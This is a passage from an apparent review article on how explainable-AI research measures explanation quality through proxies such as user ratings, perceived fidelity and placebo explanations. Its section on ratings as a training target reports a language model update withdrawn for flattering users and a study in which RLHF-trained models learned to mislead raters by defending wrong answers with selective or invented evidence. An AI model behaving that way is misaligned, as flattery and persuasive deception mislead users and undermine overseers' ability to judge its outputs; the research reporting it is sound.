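# Indirect measures of explanation quality: user ratings, perceived fidelity, training value and learning gains

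## What a good explanation is, and why studies measure something else

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why automated systems produce the outputs they do. In this field, an explanation can be anything that serves that purpose, such as highlighted words, similar past examples, a rule or a paragraph of written reasons. Researchers who build explanation methods need to know whether the explanations are good. They usually assess this indirectly, by measuring something closely related to quality but easier to obtain, such as readers' ratings. This is called a proxy measure.

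A lender might use software to advise its loan officers. The software recommends refusing an application and gives as its reason that the applicant has held a job for only seven months and already owes a lot on credit cards. A researcher has to judge how good that reason is.

### What "good" can mean

The researcher might want to know whether job tenure and card debt really produced the recommendation. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If the system relied on the applicant's postcode, and would have refused the same person even after ten years in the job, the stated reason has little fidelity, however sensible it sounds. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives a case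 where this easily happens. Engineers sometimes attach a separate text generator to a system and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write what a person would say, but nothing ensures that its text reflects the computation behind the output. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

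A reason can also be good because it helps its reader. The loan officer may come to understand the system well enough to predict how it will treat the next applicant, or may make better decisions, approving more of the loans that borrowers go on to repay. Understanding the system does not guarantee better decisions. An officer can know exactly how it weighs debt and still approve the wrong loans if its predictions are poor and the officer has no better information.

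Researchers disagree about whether plausibility belongs on this list. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as an aim of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People use explanations to learn, to check whether the explainer has understood, to correct the explainer, to assign blame and to persuade, and being convincing is the goal only when they want to persuade. But there is some evidence that plausibility and fidelity are correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had the language model GPT-4o score written explanations on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency, and compared the scores with a fidelity measure taken from inside the models that wrote them. The correlation was positive, but the sample was small and the correlation was across models, with larger models tending to do well on both measures.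 It is therefore little help in deciding which of two explanations from the same system is true.

How good an explanation is also depends on who reads it. An engineer looking for a fault, an applicant who wants to know what to change and a regulator checking for discrimination could all need different things from the same sentence about job tenure. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) concludes that no single metric is enough, and proposes something like a nutrition label, which would state an explanation's purpose and report several scores side by side.

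### Why direct observation is hard

To measure fidelity, a researcher needs to know what actually caused the output, which is unknown for most modern systems. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a classifier that labels a photograph "bird" and a heatmap of the regions that supposedly mattered. If the heatmap highlights the bird, the classifier may have used the bird, or it may have used the background and the heatmap is wrong. If the heatmap highlights the background, either the classifier has learned to rely on irrelevant features or the heatmap is wrong. In both cases, a researcher can't tell which is true by looking at the image.

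The same problem arises with credit data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared explanation methods on three kinds of model trained on a public German credit dataset and found that the methods disagreed about the same models. This does not prove any one method wrong, since they may define importance differently, but it does mean that researchers cannot treat one method's output as the truth when judging the others. Researchers can instead test explanation methods on a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists as a common strategy. However, a method that succeeds on a simple model may not work on the opaque systems that need explaining.

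Researchers also can't observe a reader's understanding directly. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, distinguishes perceived understanding (what users believe they have grasped) from actual understanding (how accurate their picture of the system is). A questionnaire measures only perceived understanding. According to *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an evaluation guide by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, and they may feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Researchers can get closer to actual understanding by having users think aloud as they work, but then someone has to transcribe and code hours of talk. Asking users to predict the system's next output is much faster but reveals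 much less about what they understand.

Decisions are recorded, but the target task, the real activity that an explanation is supposed to improve, is slow and expensive to study. A loan takes months or years to succeed or fail, and a refused application produces no repayment outcome to score. Some researchers have studied real lending decisions with a lender's help. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made significantly better approval decisions when they had both machine explanations and a large volume of information about the applicant, so the benefit did not come from the explanations alone.

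It is also not always clear which decision is better. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When the explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Those explanations made decisions worse for the lender's profits, but they did what an explanation should if the standard is fair treatment. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes other effects that a laboratory study would have difficulty measuring. An explanation of a credit score, for example, might lead a borrower to change financial habits or a legislator to change the rules.

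### Judging the explanation itself

The closest thing to a direct assessment is inspecting the explanation before any user sees it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "goodness checklist" for this. In the 2023 version, a judge answers yes or no to seven statements about whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, and whether it helps the judge understand how the system works, how to use it, how accurate or reliable it is, and how far to trust it. In a proper experiment, the judges should not be the people who built the system.

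The checklist takes little effort to use, and it will catch an explanation that is vague or leaves out something users obviously need. In the loan example, it would show that the stated reason doesn't indicate how often the system is wrong. But it has a large gap, because none of its seven items covers whether the explanation is true to the system, although a set of slides by Hoffman (2019) lists "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria found in the literature. A judge could tick the same boxes for the reason about job tenure even if the system had used the postcode instead.

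It is also odd that a checklist of the explanation's own properties repeatedly uses the word "me". A judge who says "this helps me understand" is reporting a reaction, and an AI researcher's reaction may be a poor guide to a loan officer's. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the items closely resemble those in their satisfaction questionnaire for users, and that the difference lies in who answers and when. They also hold that explanation is an interaction that depends on what the user knows and wants, not a property of statements. If that is right, inspecting an explanation before users see it can only be a first filter.

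### From expert systems to explainable AI

These difficulties predate current systems, but their relative importance has changed. Mueller and colleagues divide the history into three generations. In the 1970s, programs called expert systems stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. When a user asked why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, MYCIN translated the relevant rules into readable English. Because these were the rules it had run, its explanations were faithful with almost no extra work.

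Showing the steps a program followed was not enough to explain its advice. One MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The program could display that rule but not the reason living there mattered, because nobody had put the reason in. Johanna Moore and William Swartout, two researchers of the period, called the belief that replaying a program's steps explains them the "recap as explanation" myth. The failure mattered because physicians cared about explanations. In a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical advice program should have, explaining its decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

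By the mid-1980s a second generation of work aimed to fit explanations to the person receiving them, and it overlapped with the design of tutoring systems. GUIDON reused MYCIN's rules for teaching. It took a student's requests for patient data and stated hypotheses, then worked backwards through the rules to infer which ones the student was not considering. A tutoring system can be judged by whether students do better on a test. Apprentices with three years' experience trained for about 25 hours on Sherlock, a tutor for finding faults in electronic circuits, and on a later test they outperformed technicians with ten years or more. The researcher who ran the evaluation credited realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the score reflects the whole course of training and is little evidence about the explanations within it.

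Research on explanation then slowed for roughly two decades, which Mueller and colleagues call the "explainability winter". It revived in the mid-2010s with deep neural networks, which learn from data and contain no rules written by specialists. Even their developers often do not understand how they work. The third generation therefore began without the dependable record of its own reasons that MYCIN had, but with far better means of producing fluent text and attractive pictures.

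Mueller and colleagues reviewed the studies that had tested AI explanations on people. Most had not checked beforehand whether the explanations were good, and none had included a deliberately deficient explanation for comparison. Without such a comparison, a study cannot show that its measure would have detected a bad explanation. Few studies directly examined what users had come to believe about the system. Many relied on students or online crowd workers, usually fewer than a hundred.

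### How researchers evaluate explanations now

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Most discussions of evaluation start from the three levels they set out there. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task, such as loan officers deciding loans. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, for instance by asking members of the public to predict the system's output from its explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a formal quantity, such as how few factors the explanation mentions. Each step away from the real task makes evaluation cheaper but adds an assumption. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed measures were most appropriate for kinds of explanation that human experiments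 had already validated.

Researchers have not followed that order in practice. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that application-grounded evaluation is rare in research on language systems because it takes so long and each study fits only one application. Meanwhile, computed measures have multiplied. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that introduce or use them, and still had 41 groups after merging measures that work alike. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable systems. Some of these are surely the same property under different names, since Speith also reported synonyms and overlapping terms. Studies with human participants are no more uniform. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*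 (2024) examined 73 of them and found that only 19 used an evaluation framework that any other study in the set had used.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure for the share of explainable AI papers that test explanations on people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a large publications database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. After reading those 253, they found that 128 included an actual human evaluation, or 0.7% of all 18,254.

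The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered phrases such as "user experiment", "user evaluation" and "human feedback", but not "user study", a term many researchers would use. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Surveys that worked through smaller sets of papers found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found user evaluations in one in five. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 62 studies that found no user evaluation in 41%, so most did test on users. The share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but for papers that propose new methods, one in five is probably a fairer guide than 0.7%.

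Suh and colleagues' more useful finding may be how the 128 papers ran their human studies. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative. Although such studies involve people, they still measure a weak proxy for explanation quality.

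In practice, then, researchers choose among proxies, and each should be judged by its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the quality it is said to measure. The table lists five common proxies and the assumption each depends on.

| Proxy | Who or what responds | What the study records | What must be true for the record to reflect quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | People who read the explanation | Scores for satisfaction, clarity or helpfulness | Readers can tell an explanation that informs them from one that merely pleases them |
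| Perceived fidelity | People who read the explanation | Their judgement that it matches how the system worked | Readers have evidence about the system beyond the explanation itself |
| Simulation accuracy | A person or a model | The share of the system's outputs predicted correctly | The explanation does not give the answer away, and the predictor does worse without it |
| Training value | A second, "student" model | The student's improvement when explanations join its training data | The content of the explanations causes the improvement, not the extra text or hints at the answer |
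| Learning gain | People receiving instruction | The change in test scores from before to after, against a control group | The test requires the idea and not a copied solution, and the groups differ only in the explanations they receive |

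## Ratings from learners and users

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask readers what they think of it. The researcher can get a rating within minutes, without access to the system's inner workings. But readers can like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with what it tells them, so the ratings depend heavily on what the researcher asks.

### What the questions ask

The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. It takes a user a second and gives the company a lot of data, but a thumbs-up could mean that the answer was right, the explanation was clear or the tone was friendly. Online learning systems often ask one question about helpfulness instead. In *AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016), learners rated how helpful an explanation of a maths problem was for their learning, from 1 (not helpful at all) to 10 (extremely helpful).

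The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published alongside their goodness checklist, is a widely used questionnaire in explainable AI. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. After working with the system, users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Seven cover the same points as the checklist, such as detail, completeness and when to trust the system. The other is that the explanation is "useful to my goals".

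Researchers still use the scale, often with small changes. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German translation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) replaced "my goals" with "the intended goals", so readers rate the explanation against the designer's goals instead of their own.

The scale is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. Hoffman and colleagues showed a nine-item draft to 35 people at a DARPA research meeting and asked which items were essential for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. It was the only item on which agreeing meant criticizing the explanation, so a user who tends to agree with everything will now give a high score. The items were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where the maximum is 1. But alpha would also be high if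 every item measured the same general liking for the explanation.

Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was only marginally significant (p < .08) with so few people. The published scale has eight five-point items and a maximum score of 40, so the volunteers presumably filled in a longer version. A more serious limitation is that the bad explanations were obviously bad, so the test doesn't show whether the scale can detect explanations that read well but are uninformative.

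Other questionnaires have had even less testing. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the System Causability Scale, which has ten items adapted from a standard usability questionnaire, had been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. The XEQ scale is designed for conversations in which a user asks a system several questions. It covers learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment of the explanation's goals, and engagement. Engagement is an even less direct measure of explanation quality, because a user can enjoy a conversation without learning anything from it.

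Researchers can also show people two explanations side by side and ask which is better, which reduces the problem of people using rating scales differently. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used this method with 166 online shoppers, who compared explanations of why a language model had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One explanation highlighted words in the review and the other gave reasons in everyday language. Participants compared them on 13 items covering understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort. One item was which explanation "convinced me more that the review was (not) fake". The model had classified every review in the study correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, which is when persuasiveness does harm.

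Adding items to a questionnaire does not necessarily add information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) collected ratings for 30 scenarios with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Participants' scores for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust all tended to be high when they were satisfied and low when they were dissatisfied. These qualities may make people satisfied, or people may form one overall impression and rate every item according to it, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

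### Choosing explanations by their ratings

AXIS is a useful test case because its designers used ratings to choose explanations and then measured what people learned from them. They worked with ASSISTments, an online maths platform that had hundreds of problems without explanations. They paid 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve four algebra and probability problems. After answering each problem, participants saw the correct answer, and AXIS then showed them an existing explanation, prompted them to write one, or did both.

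A new explanation entered the pool for its problem only if it was longer than 60 characters and its writer claimed above-average knowledge of such problems and rated the explanation's chance of helping another learner above 6 out of 10. Participants wrote 60 to 72 explanations for each problem, and 9 to 12 of them met these criteria.

AXIS then used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing two risks, to choose which explanation to show each new learner. Always showing the explanation rated best so far could let one lucky rating keep a mediocre explanation on top, while showing them all equally often would give many learners a bad one. Thompson sampling shows each explanation with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. To do this, the program keeps a probability distribution for the quality of each explanation, draws one random value from each distribution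 and shows the explanation with the highest value. An explanation with few ratings has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for it to be shown again.

AXIS uses beta distributions. Beta(*a*, *b*) can be read as a record of *a* successes and *b* failures, with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). A rating of *r* out of 10 counts as *r* successes and 10 − *r* failures:

Beta(*a*, *b*) → Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + 10 − *r*)

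Every explanation starts at Beta(19, 1), as if it had already received a 9 and a 10. Its expected rating is therefore 10 × 19/20 = 9.5, so AXIS is likely to try it. Suppose the first two learners both give it a 5. These ratings add 10 successes and 10 failures, so the distribution becomes Beta(29, 11) and the expected rating falls to 10 × 29/40 = 7.25. This is still well above 5 because of the optimistic start, but after ten ratings of 5 the expected rating would be 5.75. The scheme treats each learner's rating as ten independent observations, which makes its estimates more certain than they should be.

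Williams and colleagues then tested the explanations on 524 new people. For each problem, they randomly assigned participants to see the answer alone, an explanation from the AXIS pool, one the filter had discarded, or one written by ASSISTments' instructional designer. Participants then solved twelve more problems without feedback. Four were the original problems with different numbers and names, and eight were transfer problems, which needed the same idea in a new form. To calculate AXIS's results, the researchers weighted each explanation by how likely the system was to show it after its first 150 learners.

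AXIS's explanations were rated 6.83 on average, against 6.03 for the discarded ones. Accuracy rose by 12% between the original and later problems among people who saw AXIS's explanations, by 2.7% among those who saw only answers, and by 2% among those who saw discarded explanations. AXIS's explanations also improved performance on the transfer problems by 9 to 12%. Participants' confidence that they could solve a similar problem rose by 0.71 on a ten-point scale with AXIS's explanations and did not rise with answers alone. AXIS's explanations did not differ significantly from the instructional designer's in rated helpfulness or in their effect on confidence or accuracy. However, only about 30 people saw each AXIS explanation, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

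The explanations with higher ratings also taught people more, but this does not show that later learners' ratings added anything. A filter had removed the discarded explanations based only on their length and their writers' opinions of themselves and their work, and it could account for the entire gap between 12% and 2%. A better comparison would be between high-rated and low-rated explanations that had all passed the filter. Williams and colleagues had the data for this, because they had randomised every explanation in the pool, but they do not report the comparison.

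One example suggests that the ratings helped AXIS choose better explanations. For a problem about drawing cookies from a jar, the filter admitted an explanation that told the reader to "run a trial until the chocolate cookie is picked out". Learners rated it poorly, and AXIS showed it less and less. In the later test it averaged 4.2, compared with 5.2 for an explanation of the same problem that the filter had rejected.

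*Enhancing Online Problems Through Instructor-Centered Tools for Randomized Experiments* (Williams, Rafferty and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that later applied the same approach in three Harvard courses. In a public policy course, the instructor expected students to prefer a technical explanation of statistical power to an analogy with telescopes, and worried that the analogy would confuse or frustrate them. The ratings slightly favoured the analogy, which eased that worry. In a probability course, students rated a full worked solution above a hint, and a hint above the bare answer. But a hint leaves more of the work to the student, and the ratings don't show whether the hint or the full solution led to more learning.

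Teachers might be better judges than learners, though the one trial here is inconclusive. Patikorn (2021), in *Improvement on Hint and Explanation Crowdsourcing Method for an Online Learning Platform*, asked ASSISTments teachers to rate hints and explanations from "useless" to "very useful", and got 25 usable responses. The hint writers' average scores all fell between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, a narrow range for ranking them. In a randomised trial, students who received hints according to this ranking answered 3.2 percentage points more problems correctly at the first attempt than students who received hints according to a random order of approved teachers (p = .106). Only 183 of the 2,020 students had done enough work to be included. The ranked group also drew on a larger set of hint writers, so even a clear benefit could not have been attributed to the ratings alone.

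### Placebo explanations

A stricter test is to give people a placebo explanation, which has the form of a reason but carries no useful information, and see whether they notice. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters approached people at a photocopier and asked to go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the experimenter gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed if they heard the real one. People apparently paid attention to the content of the reason when the request was more inconvenient.

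Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), tested the idea on software that recommends what to eat. They gave participants no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one, and found that placebos may produce levels of trust similar to real explanations. With 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, so the finding is tentative but still a reason for caution.

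Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen of the University of Tulsa ran two larger experiments that measured performance as well as ratings. One taught chess tactics to workers on Mechanical Turk, and the other taught pension decisions to people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. In both, participants practised a task with no explanations, placebo explanations or useful explanations, then took a test without help and rated the experience on a seven-point scale. The two papers use separate data, but they share authors and a design and use similar surveys, so they are less independent than two studies by separate teams would be.

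In the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants practised on up to ten puzzles and took a test of up to five. The puzzles taught forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. For one puzzle, the placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants could already infer from the recommendation. The useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

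The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a participant who found both correct moves in 30 seconds scored 1/√60, or about 0.129. The group with useful explanations also averaged about 0.129 on the test. The placebo group averaged 0.102, equivalent to finding both moves in about 48 seconds. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took very long or had many mistakes, so these averages don't measure how often people succeeded.

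In the pension experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) assigned 63 people to each group. Participants chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to maximise their total payout. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. After each practice answer, all participants saw the best age. The placebo group might also read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The group given the useful version read that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to increase the monthly payments. Participants could apply that reasoning to the next case, whereas the placebo only repeated the answer.

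| Measure | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: mean test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security: mean test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, participants given useful explanations did significantly better than those given placebos. Their advantage over participants given no explanation was not significant in chess. In the pension experiment, it was significant for the bonus money participants earned but not for their average error. Placebos did not help on either test, and in the chess experiment they may have misled people about their own ability. The placebo group scored significantly better than the group without explanations during practice, while the program was still recommending moves, but its score then fell by 21% on the test.

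The ratings showed almost none of this. In the chess experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the AI agent, or in how helpful they found its explanations. Participants who received the useful explanations tended to give slightly lower ratings. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that some participants found explanations annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

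In the pension experiment, satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent for placebos and useful explanations, to within half a point on the seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that users are just as satisfied with placebos, but their data firmly support this for only one of the three ratings. For satisfaction with the practice and perceived explanatory power, they found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, though ratings of explanatory power were higher for the useful explanations (p = .09). A larger study might well find that users perceive a small difference, but it would probably be too small to help a researcher with only a few dozen ratings.

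Some of the ratings did correlate with test performance. People with smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and thought the explanations more powerful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to performance (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that people rate explanations highly when they have done well, whatever explanations they received. The order of events probably contributed, because participants saw their error and their bonus after every test answer before filling in the survey. One survey statement was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and people who had just seen themselves do badly had good reason to disagree with it.

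People who rate an explanation straight after reading it, as in AXIS, don't have that kind of evidence. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users who saw partial explanations of a system overestimated how well they understood it, then lowered their estimates after taking a test. Researchers who have to rely on ratings could therefore make them more informative by letting people try the task first, although they would then have the test scores as well.

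Both Tulsa experiments also gave each participant only one kind of explanation. Someone who reads that a move is "the most advantageous" may not realise that a better explanation was possible. Most people would surely prefer the explanation about the fork if they saw both side by side. If so, pairwise comparisons would reveal placebos that separate ratings miss, but neither experiment tested this.

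Readers do notice some bad explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser, with help from an AI's prediction. Participants who also saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had low fidelity, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In an image classification study by Nourani and colleagues, summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, levels of confidence differed significantly between meaningless and meaningful heatmaps. A sentence that says the best option is best is harder to catch than a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a photograph, perhaps because the sentence contradicts nothing, whereas the viewer can see that the heatmap is wrong.

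### Length and confident wording

Language models can write fluent, confident explanations of any length, so it matters whether fluency, confidence and length affect people's ratings. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy.

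Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which more complex explanations left users less satisfied. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, satisfaction was highest when people considered the complexity about right, and low ratings were more common when they found an explanation much too simple or much too complex. These findings are compatible because a long explanation can be easy to read, and people may skim it and take its length as a sign that the system is competent. A complex explanation requires effort, which people dislike. Participants also answered different questions, in one study about whether the answer was right and in the others about whether they were satisfied.

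Ratings can depend on an explanation's tone as well as its length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people check language-model outputs for errors and varied how assertive the outputs were. Raters underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive text. If researchers compare two explanation methods by their ratings, the one with the more confident style could therefore score higher without being more informative. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching explanations for length and tone before collecting ratings, but this is difficult when one method produces pictures and the other produces prose.

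### Ratings as a training target

AXIS could only choose among explanations that learners had already written, whereas developers of language models use people's ratings to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This training also rewards features that raise ratings without improving the output. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this for assertiveness, which increased disproportionately in models trained on human feedback.

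In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. It also concerned whole replies, not explanations in particular.

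Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with human feedback to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each output. After training, the models were better at convincing people they were right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. These defences count as explanations here, and training made them more persuasive but no more truthful.

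The time limit affects how far this result generalizes. Raters with hours to read the passage would have caught more of the errors, and developers can give their raters more time or better tools. But most people who click a thumbs-up button spend only seconds on it.

Designers can optimise explanations for approval without any training. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then wrote prompts that made ChatGPT justify its classifications with the same cues. The team told the model to make the explanations easy to understand, trustworthy and actionable, and revised the prompts until two researchers were happy with the results. The prompts were not meant to reproduce the classifier's own logic, but the questionnaire still asked participants which explanation made the AI's decision-making "more transparent". A high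 score on that item would reflect how closely the text resembled the participants' own reasoning, which was the designers' goal.

### Ratings as a measure of acceptance

The designers of that system argue that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an output, and that explanations should be judged by whether they meet their stated goals in use. Hoffman and colleagues could defend their scale similarly. They defined satisfaction as a feeling of understanding and recommended separate measures for what users know, so they are not responsible if others treat a satisfaction score as a measure of understanding.

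Acceptance also matters in itself. An explanation cannot teach anyone who does not read it. In Patikorn's trial, 967 of the 2,020 students requested no hints or explanations during the week of the experiment, although many of them had no work to do on the platform that week. If people find a system's explanations tedious or confusing, they may stop opening them, and designers could learn of the problem from low ratings before that happens. Sometimes a reader only wants reassurance. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know that a prescription recommended by software is for the right condition, but probably doesn't want to know about the chemistry.

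This is a reasonable defence of using ratings to find explanations that people can't follow or don't like. It gives much less support for using them to decide which of two well-liked explanations is more informative, though researchers often want ratings for such purposes. Ratings are also an indirect measure of willingness to read, since a working system can record whether people open its explanations and come back for more. Experiments can seldom measure this directly because their participants are usually paid to read. The 166 online shoppers also could not move on from a pair of explanations until a two-minute timer had run out.

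## Judgements of whether an explanation is true to the system

Perceived fidelity is a reader's judgement that an explanation matches how the system worked. Most readers have no way to check this, because they see only the output and the explanation, not the computation that produced the output. This limits the measure, even though it sounds much closer to what researchers want to know than a general rating does.

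### What the questions ask

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used two typical questions in experiments with an AI that judged how fatty a plate of food was. For each photograph, the AI gave either a list of ingredients it had supposedly recognised or four pictures of similar plates. In one experiment, 183 people answered yes or no to "The AI based its decision on appropriate examples/ingredients". In another, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked more directly, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

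The statement about ingredients presupposes that the explanation gives the AI's actual reason, which is what a researcher would most want to test. Someone who agrees that bacon is an appropriate reason to call a plate fatty has judged the reason to be good but only assumed that the AI used it. In this experiment the assumption could not be true, because the AI was simulated and there was no classifier for the explanation to match.

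Participants could check the explanations against the food in the photograph. Some explanations were visibly wrong, such as one that listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Participants still called the ingredients or examples appropriate about half the time in these cases, compared with about 80% of the time overall. The question therefore detects some mistakes, but only those visible in the photograph.

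The question about understanding was even less sensitive. Ratings averaged 3.84 among people who saw explanations and 3.67 among people who saw only the AI's recommendation. The difference was statistically significant, but the second group felt they understood the AI almost as well despite being told nothing about how it worked.

To judge fidelity, a reader needs evidence beyond the explanation, such as access to the model, a record of its outputs on many cases, or the chance to change an input and see what happens. Without it, readers can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a sensible reason. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, similarly argue that asking people to choose the best of several explanations roughly measures plausibility and doesn't evaluate fidelity at all.

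### One review and two classifiers

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and has learned to rely on the word "Friday" because most training reviews that mentioned Friday happened to be negative. It labels this review negative: "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat, even on a Friday night." A second classifier gives the same label because of the words "dull" and "flat". A reader sees the review, the label and some highlighted words, and rates how well the highlights show what the classifier did.

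| Highlighted words | If the classifier relies on "Friday" | If the classifier relies on "dull" and "flat" |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "flat" | High plausibility, low fidelity | High plausibility, high fidelity |
| "Friday" | Low plausibility, high fidelity | Low plausibility, low fidelity |

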